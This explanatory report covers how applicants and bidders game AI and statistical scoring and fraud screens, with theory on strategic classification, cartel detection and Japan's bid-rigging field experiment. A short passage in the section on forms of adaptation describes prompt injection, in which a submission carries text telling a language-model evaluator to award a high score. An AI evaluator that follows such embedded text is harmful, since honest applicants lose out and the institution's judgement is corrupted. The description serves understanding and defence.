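# How applicants and bidders adapt to AI systems that score and screen their submissions

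## What automated scoring and screening do, and what counts as gaming them

Governments, research funders, colleges and employers often receive more bids, proposals and applications than their staff can read closely, and they have begun to use software for part of the sorting. An AI evaluator is any automated system that scores, ranks or filters these submissions. The term covers both a formula that adds up points for price and experience and a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can read a proposal and write an opinion of it. Some applicants and bidders change what they submit once they know or guess what the system rewards, and any such change is adaptation. Adaptation includes both studying for a test and memorising leaked answers, which the institution has trouble telling apart because it sees only the final mark.

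In public procurement, where governments buy from private firms, AI mostly supports officials. South Korea's competition authority checks about 60,000 procurement cases a year for signs of collusion, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement*, which also lists scoring algorithms for suppliers in South Africa. Colleges including Virginia Tech and Caltech are using AI to help with essays and transcripts, Bloomberg Law reported in *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). The U.S. Department of Education screens every applicant for federal student aid for identity fraud. Research funders disagree about using AI. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* describes a pilot at the US health research agency in which language models summarise submissions for human experts. CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, used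 an AI "triage" to reject half the proposals in a funding call, then promised to redo the review after a backlash, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Many funders still bar their reviewers from using such tools. The US National Institutes of Health's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) does so on grounds of confidentiality. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to have a model summarise or assess a proposal, even if the model runs on their own computer. The rules are looser for funders themselves. Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which the main British funders revised in June 2026, lets funders process applications with secure AI tools as long as the tools do not make the funding decisions.

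### Scorers and thresholds

A scorer turns a submission into a number. In the older design its builders choose features, meaning things a computer can measure, such as the price in a bid or the word count of an essay, and give each a weight. They set the weights by judgement or fit them to past submissions that people have already marked. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, take a school course as their example:

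final grade = (weight on test × test score) + (weight on homework × homework score)

Many statistical scorers are longer versions of that line. A language model doesn't need a list of features. The institution writes a rubric setting out the criteria and what earns each mark, gives it to the model with the submission, and asks for a score. This is much quicker to set up, but because nobody has chosen the features, people can't tell from the rubric which phrases will change the score, and can only find out by trying some.

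Someone has to set a threshold before a score can decide which submissions advance. Human panels use thresholds too. At NIH, at least three reviewers give each application a preliminary score from 1 to 9, and the whole group generally discusses only those with average scores in the top half, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The position of the threshold affects who adapts and how. In the mathematical model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants close to the threshold prefer manipulation, which is easier but may fail, to real improvement, which is harder but certain to work.

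### Fraud screens, false positives and base rates

A fraud screen is a rule or model that flags submissions as probably false or collusive. It has little to do with merit, since a strong application can come from a stolen identity. Often the evidence is in the links between submissions, which someone reading a single form could easily miss. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Potential Fraud Involving FAFSA from Dependent Students with Unusual Parent Data* describes 12,026 student identities whose aid forms shared 1,991 parent identities, about six students per parent identity.

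Screens make two kinds of error. A false positive is an honest submission that the screen flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it passes. How likely a flagged submission is to be fraudulent depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all submissions that are fraudulent. Suppose 10,000 submissions arrive and 1 in 100 is fraudulent. The screen catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest submissions. The left-hand column of figures below shows the outcome.

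| | 1% fraudulent | 1% fraudulent, after half of those caught learn to pass | 31.4% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 90 | 45 | 2,826 |
| Frauds missed | 10 | 55 | 314 |
| Honest submissions flagged | 495 | 495 | 343 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 8% | 89% |

At a base rate of 1 per cent, more than five flags in six fall on honest people. For half the flags to be correct, the screen would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 per cent of honest submissions. The right-hand column uses the rate at California's community colleges. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026), citing ABC News, reports that they identified 31.4 per cent of their applications as fraudulent in 2024. At that rate, most of the same screen's flags would be correct, so an accuracy figure from one setting is a poor guide to how the screen will perform in another.

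The middle column matters most for adaptation. When fraudsters learn to pass, the honest people whom the screen flags by mistake stay flagged because they don't know what triggered the flag, so the screen becomes less accurate even though no one has changed it. The institution can lower the threshold to catch more frauds, but this also flags more honest submissions. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to, since a request to show an identity card does far less harm than an automatic rejection.

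### Why every score rests on proxies

A funder wants to know what a project will discover, and a college wants to know how a student will do over four years. Neither can measure that when it has to decide, so they use proxies, measurable features that stand in for the quality of interest, as a test score stands in for learning. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces the gap between proxy and goal to practical limits. Decisions cannot wait for long-term outcomes, and an exam can hold only so many questions. A journal has to decide whether to accept a study before anyone knows whether it will replicate.

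Competition then widens the gap. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, and *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* gives Strathern's better-known short version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Goodhart's point from the social scientist Campbell's point that participants exploit metrics. Goodhart was concerned that inference breaks down when the rules change. A scorer fitted to essays that students wrote before it existed may therefore misjudge the essays they write afterwards, even if none of them cheats.

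Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that keeping the scoring rule secret is a weak remedy for gaming, because people learn about the rule by watching the decisions, and in the meantime insiders who know how it works have an advantage over everyone else.

### Gaming and improvement

Applicants and bidders can raise their scores by improving the underlying quality, or they can game the scoring or screening system by raising the score or avoiding a flag without improving that quality. Using a proxy for quality usually encourages both.

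The South Korean procurement screen uses the number of bidders, the pattern of their prices and how often the same firms win. Firms that rig bids agree among themselves who will win a contract and at what price. If they ended the agreement, the tender would become competitive. If they instead had a friendly firm submit another losing bid, the tender would look more competitive without becoming so.

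Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, note that a grant panel can reasonably call a project more feasible when its data and preliminary results already exist. An applicant who spends three months on a pilot study has made the project more feasible, while one who fills the feasibility section with an old dataset unrelated to the question has not. Dropping a hard question for one where the data already exist is harder to classify as either improvement or gaming. The new project really is more feasible, but Trattner and LaRosa worry that if everyone does this, neglected subjects will stay neglected.

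An admissions essay scorer might give credit for length because developed arguments tend to run longer. A student could get that credit by redrafting and finding more to say, or by saying the same thing twice.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction exact. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true outcome, while improvement changes both. For a whole population they define

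improvement = average true quality after people have adapted to the rule − average true quality before

and they classify a rule as encouraging improvement if the result is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Their example is a software company that gives job applicants credit for contributions to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has improved them. If skill leads people to contribute and the contributing teaches them nothing, the rule has produced a lot of extra contributions and no extra skill. The applications look identical in both cases, and so do the correlations in the company's old data. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who designs a rule that encourages improvement must, along the way, have solved a problem of cause and effect.

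Miller and colleagues show that a scoring rule can encourage improvement even when it uses a proxy that has no causal effect on quality. This happens when the easiest way to raise the proxy involves improving the quality behind it, as with an exam that is easier to study for than to cheat on. The effort each response takes therefore matters as much as what causes quality, and an institution rarely knows either. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier models, many of which sort features in advance into those that people can truly improve and those they can only fake. Sorting them this way requires knowledge of the field that is often unavailable.

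"Gaming" is also a judgment made from the institution's point of view. A researcher with a good idea but weak English who uses an AI tool to correct the prose raises the score without changing the idea, which on a strict reading is gaming. But the correction may make the score more accurate, because the reviewer no longer marks the idea down for its grammar, and the British funders' statement expressly allows it.

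### Four forms of adaptation

The mildest form of gaming is wording a submission to fit the scoring rule. Applicants may repeat phrases from the call for proposals, use the keywords in a job advertisement, or have a language model redraft the whole submission in the style that tends to win. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding, but this correlation cannot show that the wording was the cause.

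Some applicants include text meant only for the software. Hidden text is text that software extracts from a document but a human reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white page or type too small to notice. It works because extraction software generally ignores how characters look. An applicant may use it to add keywords for a simple filter. If a language model reads the submission, an applicant may also try prompt injection, which means placing text in the submission to steer the model. The model receives the institution's instructions and the applicant's document as one run of text, with no firm barrier between them, so it may follow a sentence in the document that tells it to give a high score. Hidden text and prompt injection can overlap, but hidden keywords give no instructions, and a prompt injection can be in plain view.

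Applicants can improve their odds without knowing the scoring rule by sending more submissions, provided the scoring involves some luck. If each application has a 10 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, three applications give a 27 per cent chance of at least one success. AI tools reduce the work of writing the extra applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round, with some deadlines still to come. The previous record was 33,640. NIH gives no cause for the rise, so it may or may not be adaptation. Either way, reviewers have more applications to handle, and panels will discuss 30 to 35 per cent of them in most meetings instead of the usual half.

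The last form of gaming is concealing conduct or identity so that a submission looks ordinary to a fraud screen. Bidders in a cartel set their prices to look like those of competing bidders. "Ghost students", the subject of ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026), apply for student aid under stolen identities. The only real improvement open to these bidders and applicants is to stop the fraud.

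### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical theory to work out what people would do if they knew the rule and weighed the benefits against the drawbacks, but not how many people actually behave that way. Randomised field experiments come closest to measuring this. Researchers reveal the rule to randomly chosen participants and compare them with the rest. The difference between the groups measures the effect of knowing the rule. Such experiments are rare, and people in a trial with modest rewards may behave differently from a firm bidding for a motorway contract.

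Researchers can test a scorer by building submissions to fool it and counting how often they succeed. These tests can establish that a weakness exists, but not whether real applicants use it. Finding that out requires records of real submissions, and some of the best measurements come from hiring, where employers and job platforms hold very large numbers of applications. But these records show only the adaptation that somebody managed to detect, and bids from a well-hidden cartel look like competitive bids. A third kind of evidence comes from records of what happened after an institution changed its rules, for example by capping submissions or checking identities. These records cover real decisions with real money at stake, but other things usually changed in the same year, and an institution that has just introduced a reform has reasons to report that it worked.

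## What theory predicts when people know how they will be judged

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that models applicants who spend effort or money to change their features and get a favourable decision. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the subject its standard form in 2016, and Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer had modelled prediction against an adversary in a similar way in 2011. Both models are Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. In strategic classification, the institution publishes its scoring rule, applicants decide what to submit, and the institution applies the rule to their submissions. Nearly all of the theory assumes that applicants respond in the way that benefits them most, but experiments with people only partly support this assumption.

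### The game and a worked example

In the notation of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, an applicant with true features x submits the version z that maximises

β × f(z) − c(x, z)

where f(z) is 1 if the submission passes and 0 if it fails, β is the value of passing, and c(x, z) is the cost of making x look like z. This choice is the applicant's best response. The institution wants the rule f that makes the fewest mistakes about true quality once everyone has responded.

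Suppose that true scores run from 0 to 100, with one applicant at each whole number. Applicants with a true score of 70 or more are qualified, and the threshold for passing is also 70. Winning adds 10 to an applicant's payoff, each faked point subtracts 1, and applicants who would break even still fake. Someone with a true score of 65 fakes 5 points, for a net gain of 5. Someone at 55 would have to fake 15 points, which would subtract more than winning adds, so they submit an honest 55. Everyone with a true score of 60 or more passes, including ten applicants who aren't qualified.

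The institution can undo this by raising the threshold to 80. An applicant at 69 would now need 11 points, which cost more than winning is worth, and gives up. An applicant at 70 can just afford to reach 80. The people who pass are exactly those who would have passed at 70 if nobody had faked. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* contains a general proof for scores that are weighted sums: the threshold should rise by the largest amount that an applicant can profitably fake. Call that amount the reach. With a single feature,

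reach = value of winning ÷ cost per faked point

so a bigger prize has the same effect as cheaper faking. If a grant becomes ten times as valuable and faking costs the same, applicants can afford to fake ten times as many points.

When a score combines several features, applicants in this model put all their faking into the one that raises the score most for the effort. If a test and an essay carry equal weight and essay points take a tenth as much effort to fake, all the faking goes into the essay. Making it harder to cheat on the test would change nothing, and the institution would have to give the essay less weight. The result also depends on the score being a weighted sum. If a language model does the scoring, two applicants with the same score may have different easiest ways to raise it, so a single shift of the threshold might not restore the original decisions.

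Even where raising the threshold works, it hurts honest applicants. Applicants with true scores from 70 to 79 used to pass without faking anything. Now they pass only if they fake between 1 and 10 points each, or 55 points in total. Applicants also faked 55 points in total at the old threshold, but those applicants were unqualified. An applicant at 74 who refuses to fake now fails. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that more conservative thresholds benefit the institution but harm the people it judges.

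### When faking costs differ, and when they collapse

Now suppose that faking each point costs some applicants 0.5, perhaps because they can afford a good consultant, and costs others 2. Low-cost applicants can fake up to 20 points and high-cost applicants only 5. At a threshold of 80, a low-cost applicant with a true score of 60 passes and a high-cost applicant with a true score of 74 fails.

No single threshold fixes this, because low-cost applicants need 15 fewer true points to pass than high-cost ones. A threshold of 90 keeps out every unqualified low-cost applicant but rejects high-cost applicants with true scores as high as 84. A threshold of 75 admits every qualified high-cost applicant but also admits low-cost applicants with true scores as low as 55. Setting the threshold at 90 for low-cost applicants and 75 for high-cost ones would work, but the institution would have to know each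 applicant's costs, and applicants with low costs would have an incentive to hide them.

Cheap AI writing could improve matters at first. If it lowers the cost of each added point from 2 to 0.5 for people who could never afford a consultant, everyone has the same reach of 20 points, and a threshold of 90 again admits only those with a true score of at least 70. If the cost falls further, to 0.1 a point, the reach grows to 100 points, the whole scale. The institution would then need a threshold of 170, but scores stop at 100, and even an applicant with a true score of 0 can submit a 100. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) gives the general condition. Once the threshold is no higher than the lowest true score plus the reach, everyone passes and the score can no longer separate the qualified from the unqualified.

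Screening becomes less accurate well before that point. On this scale, the institution can fully restore the cutoff at 70 only if each faked point costs at least a third of a unit. If each costs 0.2 units, even the highest threshold the institution can set admits everyone with a true score of 50 or more.

### When applicants can also improve

The example so far treats every added point as fake. Kleinberg and Raghavan instead give each person a limited amount of effort to divide among activities, and look for scoring weights that steer the effort towards the useful ones. Take their course grade, and suppose that an hour of study adds 3 points to the test score and 1 to the homework score, while an hour of copying adds 4 to homework and nothing to the test. If the test has weight w and homework has weight 1 − w, then

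gain from an hour of study = 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w

gain from an hour of copying = 4(1 − w) = 4 − 4w

Students do better by studying if the test counts for more than half of the grade. But if they could also get leaked test answers, so that an hour of cheating added 4 points to both scores, no weighting would make studying the better choice.

Applicants' choices also depend on how hard it is to improve. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, applicants near the threshold prefer manipulation, while those further away improve instead if improvement is easy. If improvement is moderately hard, the furthest applicants give up on it, but some in the middle still prefer it. If it is very hard, nobody chooses it over manipulation. AI tools that make manipulation easier without making improvement easier would presumably also push applicants toward manipulation, since applicants compare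 the two.

Real improvement also changes the best threshold. For a score with one feature, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* shows that the best threshold lies between the one for applicants who never adapt and the one for applicants who only fake, so between 70 and 80 in the example. The proof assumes that someone who raises a score to 80 becomes as likely to be qualified as someone who started there. This is plausible if they raised it through coursework, but much less so if they polished an essay. The paper says its model suits skills and substantive credentials better than mere signals.

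### What repeated retraining does

An institution rarely knows how much effort or money faking takes, so it can't calculate the right threshold in advance. It may instead refit its scorer each year to the latest applicants. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction, in which using a model to make decisions changes the data it is later applied to.

In the example, the institution starts with a threshold of 70. Eleven applicants with true scores from 60 to 70 all submit a score of 70, and the institution later discovers that ten of them were unqualified. It raises the threshold to 71. The next year, the eleven applicants with true scores from 61 to 71 all submit 71, nine turn out to be unqualified, and the institution raises the threshold to 72.

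This continues until the threshold reaches 75, when six of the eleven applicants bunched there are qualified. On that year's data, a higher threshold would reject more qualified applicants than unqualified ones, so the institution stops raising it and keeps accepting five unqualified applicants a year. A threshold of 80 would have accepted no unqualified applicants, because the qualified ones would have raised their scores to 80 and the unqualified ones would have dropped out. The institution can't find that threshold by refitting, because each refit treats the submissions as fixed.

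### Publishing the rule, hiding it or drawing it by lot

Secrecy is meant to stop people from faking their way to a threshold, but its effect depends on what threshold they guess. Suppose that applicants expect last year's threshold of 70 and the institution has secretly moved to 80. Those from 60 to 69 fake their way to 70 and fail, as intended. Those from 70 to 79 see no need to fake and also fail, so the institution has exchanged ten wrong acceptances for ten wrong rejections. Secrecy works better if applicants expect 80 and the threshold is really 70, because the unqualified don't try and everyone qualified passes. But this lasts only until people find out, and in the meantime qualified applicants fake points they don't need.

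*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies secrecy over many rounds. Applicants know only the past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. While learning a good rule, an institution that hides its current one can make far more mistakes than an institution that publishes it. In the worst cases, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by about the number of different true profiles that applicants can pass off as the same submission. In the worked example that number is 11, because anyone from 60 to 70 can submit a 70.

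Part of the explanation is that applicants who can see they have no chance have no reason to fake, so the institution learns from their honest submissions what an unqualified application looks like. If the rule is hidden, they may fake anyway, and the institution learns less. These are worst-case results for learning methods that use no randomness, and they assume that a perfect rule exists. They undermine the idea that secrecy is automatically safer, but an ordinary institution might lose much less by keeping its rule secret.

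An institution can also truthfully disclose only part of its scoring rule, for instance by publishing the criteria but not their weights. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues) models applicants who share beliefs about which rule is in use, and an institution that releases just enough information to steer their behaviour and improve its accuracy.

Zuo and Khalili recommend a different remedy, randomising the threshold, on grounds of fairness. With a fixed threshold of 80, an applicant at 69 makes no effort and fails, while an applicant at 70 makes 10 units of effort and passes. They prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed threshold that some people can't reach treats near-identical people this differently. They propose drawing the threshold from a range and announcing it before anyone applies, so that people can respond to it. If the institution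 draws it evenly from between 75 and 85, the applicant at 69 passes 40 per cent of the time with an average effort of 3.2 units, and the applicant at 70 passes half the time with an average of 3.75.

The institution could also wait until applications are in to reveal which rule it drew. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), applicants respond to a mixture of rules without knowing which one they will face. Suppose the institution tosses a coin after the deadline to choose between cutoffs of 70 and 80. Faking a score of 70 succeeds only half the time, so it is worth at most 5, and applicants from 60 to 64 no longer do it. The table compares this with the other rules in the example, using averages for the coin toss.

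| Threshold | Unqualified accepted | Qualified rejected | Faking costs paid by unqualified | Faking costs paid by qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, published | 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| 75, published (where retraining stops) | 5 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| 80, published | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 80, when applicants expect 70 | 0 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| Coin toss between 70 and 80 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 15 |

The coin toss cuts the total spent on faking from 55 to 30 but causes five mistakes on average. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the institution cares about costs to other people. The institution would also have to tell a qualified applicant that a coin toss decided the outcome. If people can apply several times, a lottery favours those who can afford to keep applying.

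### Fraud screens that honest bidders always pass

Because bidders in a cartel coordinate, a badly chosen fraud screen can make the cartel stronger, a danger that doesn't arise with separate applicants. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models firms that bid in repeated procurement auctions. The lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid, up to a maximum called the reserve price. After many auctions, a competition authority tests each firm's bids, and a firm that fails faces an investigation and an expected penalty.

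If the members of a cartel all bid the reserve price and share the contracts, any one of them could bid slightly less and win the next contract at almost the full price. Members keep to the agreement only if they expect that undercutting would lose them more later than it gains now, usually because the others would start a price war. If firms care little about future profits, this threat won't deter them and they will compete. With two firms, this happens when each values profit from the next auction less than half as much as the same profit today.

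Suppose the authority investigates every firm in the industry whenever the winning price changes suddenly, since a sudden change may mark the start or collapse of a cartel. Ortner and colleagues show that this policy can enable collusion among firms that would otherwise be too impatient to sustain it. The firms all bid the reserve price. If one undercuts, the others drop their bids to cost, the winning price falls suddenly, and the authority penalises every firm, including the one that undercut. The prospect of this penalty deters undercutting that the firms could not deter on their own.

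A safe test rules this out. A test is safe if honest participants pass it almost surely, whatever their costs and information and, in this model, whatever their rivals do. A firm counts as honest, or competitive, here if every bid it makes is the most profitable one it could make in that auction taken by itself.

The proof turns on what a cartel can do to a deserter. A firm that leaves the cartel can bid in its own best interest in every auction from then on, and it will almost certainly pass a safe test even if its former partners do all they can to make it look guilty. It can also refuse to bid at a loss, so it can count on earning about zero or better. That was already its guarantee when there was no authority at all. The harshest punishment open to the cartel is therefore practically the same with the test as without it, and a cartel can enforce only what its punishments will support.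 More exactly, the most that the test can take from a deserter is

false positive rate × penalty, discounted to the present

and this shrinks towards zero as the authority collects more bids, provided that the penalty doesn't grow faster than the false positive rate falls.

Some safe tests also reduce collusion. When two firms collude in the most profitable way, both bid the reserve price and tie. Competing firms shouldn't come that close very often if bids are expensive to prepare. A bid has to earn enough when it wins to cover the cost of preparing it, so a firm that kept losing by a hair would gain by trimming its bids. The maths gives a limit:

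chance of losing by less than a given margin ≤ margin ÷ cost of preparing a bid

If preparing a bid costs at least 3 per cent of the reserve price, a firm that bids competitively should lose by less than 0.3 per cent in no more than a tenth of auctions. With enough data, a test that flags only firms well above that rate is unlikely to flag competitive ones.

A cartel can pass this test by spacing its bids out, and in some Japanese auctions close bids are oddly rare. But then the winner must sometimes bid below the reserve price, which makes collusion less profitable. Ortner and colleagues show that when firms are only just patient enough to collude, a large enough penalty can make collusion collapse. Any cartel that survives will have learned to pass almost every time, so an authority can't judge a safe test by the number of firms that fail it.

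Many familiar screens aren't safe, because an honest firm can fail them just by bidding sensibly against a cartel. One common screen for bidders who take turns winning checks whether firms that have recently won a lot of work become less likely to win. A cartel can arrange its own bids so that the record of a firm that has left the cartel shows this pattern. The authority can still use such a screen for a quick first look, as long as it investigates only firms that also fail a safe test. Some unsafe screens aren't harmful, such as those that check whether losing bids rise and fall with costs. An honest firm facing a cartel might fail one, but it could always choose to bid in a way that passes, so the cartel can't easily use the screen against it.

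The theorem requires a long record of bids from each firm. It also assumes that a firm's costs don't depend on earlier auctions, apart from changes in conditions that everyone can see. Finally, it assumes that the authority has allowed for every honest explanation that might be true. These requirements make the result hard to apply to essays and proposals. A college sees only one or two essays from each applicant, so it can't average out a screen's mistakes as an authority with hundreds of bids can. A check that honest people can pass by producing a document is closer to what the theorem describes, at least for people who have the document.

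### Whether people respond as the theory assumes

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested how 100 people in the United States responded to a scoring rule they could see. Participants advised a family member on how to divide ten hours among the parts of a college application, such as the résumé and cover letter, and a bar chart showed them how much each part counted. The first four hours on any part added 5 points each to its score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each, so participants could find the best split with arithmetic.

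When the parts had similar weights, 35 of 52 participants found an optimal split. When the weights differed, only 6 of 48 did, and with four unequal parts, only 1 of 24. In that hardest version, people gave the most important part 4.1 hours too few on average, and 18 of them spent time on a LinkedIn profile when the optimal split gave it none. This is strong evidence that people misjudge a rule even when they can see all of it. It is weaker evidence about applicants with real money or a college place at stake, who have months to think and may have professional advice. The survey took about five and a half minutes and measured how people divide honest effort, not whether they would fake anything.

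How hard people try may also depend less on the rule than the theory implies. In a loan experiment in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants were about equally willing to work to improve their qualifications whether or not the AI model favoured their group.

An institution might expect to gain when applicants are bad at gaming its rule. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that it can also lose, because qualified applicants who need a few more points may misjudge how to get them. The worked example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that only a share p of the applicants who could gain by faking actually do it, and that the share is the same among the qualified and the unqualified. Then

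wrong acceptances at a threshold of 70 = 10p

wrong rejections at a threshold of 80 = 10(1 − p)

and a threshold in between never beats the better of the two. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the institution should raise the threshold only when more than half of these applicants fake. The theory can't supply that number, and field experiments in Kenya and Japan have come closer to measuring it.

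Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, use "over-defence" to describe a rule that guards against faking that doesn't happen. They also describe "under-defence", in which people fake more than a rational applicant would because they overestimate their chances or strongly fear rejection. In their simulations, rules trained for perfectly rational applicants were 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate when the applicants were not rational. A rule that allowed for such biases did much better, but the simulated applicants were based on the same psychological theory as the rule, so the comparison is a weak guide to real people.

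Applicants who turn to an AI model for advice may behave more like the applicants in the theory. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions, and had them follow advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 exactly. The models were not given the scoring rule. In most settings their advice still raised scores about as much, on average, as the theoretical best response did, and GPT-5's advice raised them more in two of the five. This was possible because the theoretical applicants in this comparison use a straight-line approximation of the rule. The models' advice also spread effort more evenly across features than the theoretical response did.

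No people took part, so the study can't show how many applicants would ask for such advice or follow it. But it weakens the case for secrecy. If a general-purpose chatbot can guess what a hidden scorer rewards, an institution gains little by hiding the criteria, and applicants no longer need to be good at arithmetic to respond well.

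## Two randomised field experiments on revealing the rule

In 2019 two teams of economists set out to measure how people respond when they know the rule that judges them, which the theory has to assume. Each team revealed a working rule to a random selection of the firms or people it judged. In Japan the rule was a screen for bid-rigging, and the firms that learned about it seem to have evaded it while continuing to collude. In Kenya the rule was a formula that paid people according to how they used their phones. Revealing an ordinary formula made it much less accurate, while a formula the economists had designed to withstand gaming lost less than half as much accuracy.

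### Scoring auctions and the narrow-winner test

Japan's land and infrastructure ministry is the country's largest procurement buyer. It holds about 9,000 auctions a year for roads, bridges and other construction work, worth about 1.7 trillion yen ($17 billion) in total. Nearly all of them are scoring auctions, in which firms compete on quality as well as price. Each firm submits a sealed price and a proposal, the ministry gives the proposal a quality mark, and the contract goes to the firm with the highest

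score = quality ÷ price

provided that its price is no higher than the reserve price, which the ministry keeps secret. Quality marks start at 100 and typically run to about 150. On simple jobs the mark depends on facts such as how many similar projects the firm has completed, while on complicated ones the proposal itself matters more.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, built their screen around close auctions, in which two scores nearly tie. If a firm wins 100 auctions and earns 5 per cent of its price as profit, cutting its prices by 0.1 per cent would reduce its profit on each contract by about 2 per cent. The cut would still raise its total profit if it was losing more than about two auctions by less than that margin. Raising its prices by 0.1 per cent would increase its profit on each contract by about 2 per cent, so the firm would gain from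 the rise unless it was winning at least two auctions by less than that margin. A firm that bids in its own interest therefore wins at least as many close auctions as it loses. Every close auction also has a loser, so the firms can't all win more than half of them, and each must win about half.

When firms compete, narrow winners and narrow losers are therefore alike on average, and their average prices should match. This holds even if the firms differ in size and skill, because each firm narrowly wins as often as it narrowly loses.

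Cartels break the pattern because they choose the winner in advance. Suppose the reserve price is 100 million yen and the cartel's chosen winner, a firm with a quality mark of 142, bids 94 million and scores 1.511. Another member, with a mark of 150, must bid above about 99.3 million to lose. It bids 99.5 million and scores 1.508. The two scores are only 0.2 per cent apart, but the loser's price is almost 6 per cent higher. If this happens often enough, narrow losers bid visibly higher prices than narrow winners, and the firm fails the test.

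A companion test swaps the roles of price and score. It compares the firm that bid the lowest price with firms that bid slightly more, whose scores should be about as good if everyone is competing. A weak cartel member that has to lose to a strong member could bid below the strong member's price and still lose. Many bid just above it instead, perhaps out of caution, and end up with nearly the same price and a much worse score.

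Kawai and Nakabayashi illustrate the price test with Nippo, a paving company that Japan's competition authority prosecuted for rigging bids on highway contracts. News reports suggested that the cartel may have rigged ministry contracts too. In ministry auctions that Nippo entered in the 2012 fiscal year, narrow losers bid 3.7 per cent more than winners. Over the next three years, after the investigation had begun, the gap was 0.2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

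The test uses every bid in the auctions a firm entered, including its rivals' bids. An honest firm that often bids against a cartel could therefore fail, so this isn't a safe test.

### Letters to 107 suspect firms

Kawai and Nakabayashi ran both tests on just over 4,000 firms that had entered at least five ministry auctions between April 2015 and March 2017. Of these, 1,143 failed at least one test. Each test wrongly fails about one competitive firm in twenty, so many could have failed by chance. The economists calculated that up to a third of the failures on the price test might be false positives. They then inspected a plot of each firm's bids and kept the 240 firms whose pattern looked clearest. They estimated that under 2 per cent of these were false positives, assuming that judging by eye worked at least as well as picking the most extreme test results. That estimate covers only failures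 by chance, not honest firms that failed because of their rivals.

A firm that received a letter might tell its partners, so the economists randomised by group. They sorted the 240 firms into 26 groups whose members often bid in the same auctions, and matched the groups into 13 pairs by location, type of work and number of firms. They then drew one group from each pair at random, discarding any draw that left the two sides unbalanced. On 12 February 2019 they posted letters to the 107 firms in the chosen groups. An earlier draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), gives the number as 106. The remaining 133 firms received no letter.

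The letter explained the tests with Nippo's plots, then showed the firm its own plots, pointed out the resemblance and listed the auctions behind them. The two academic economists wrote that they were exploring how useful the screen was, and asked whether the firm knew of such methods and thought they might help it obey competition law. They did not threaten the firm with penalties, though bid-rigging in Japan can bring fines of up to 10 per cent of the relevant sales and up to three years in prison for the people involved. About 32 per cent of the firms replied.

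The table shows the price test results for firms that originally failed the test. The test statistic is the estimated gap divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A value above 1.65 counts as a failure.

| | Letter, before | Letter, after | No letter, before | No letter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra price bid by narrow losers, 2024 version | 2.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
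| Test statistic, 2024 version | 3.54 | 0.78 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Test statistic, 2023 draft | 8.25 | 1.56 | 5.80 | 5.66 |

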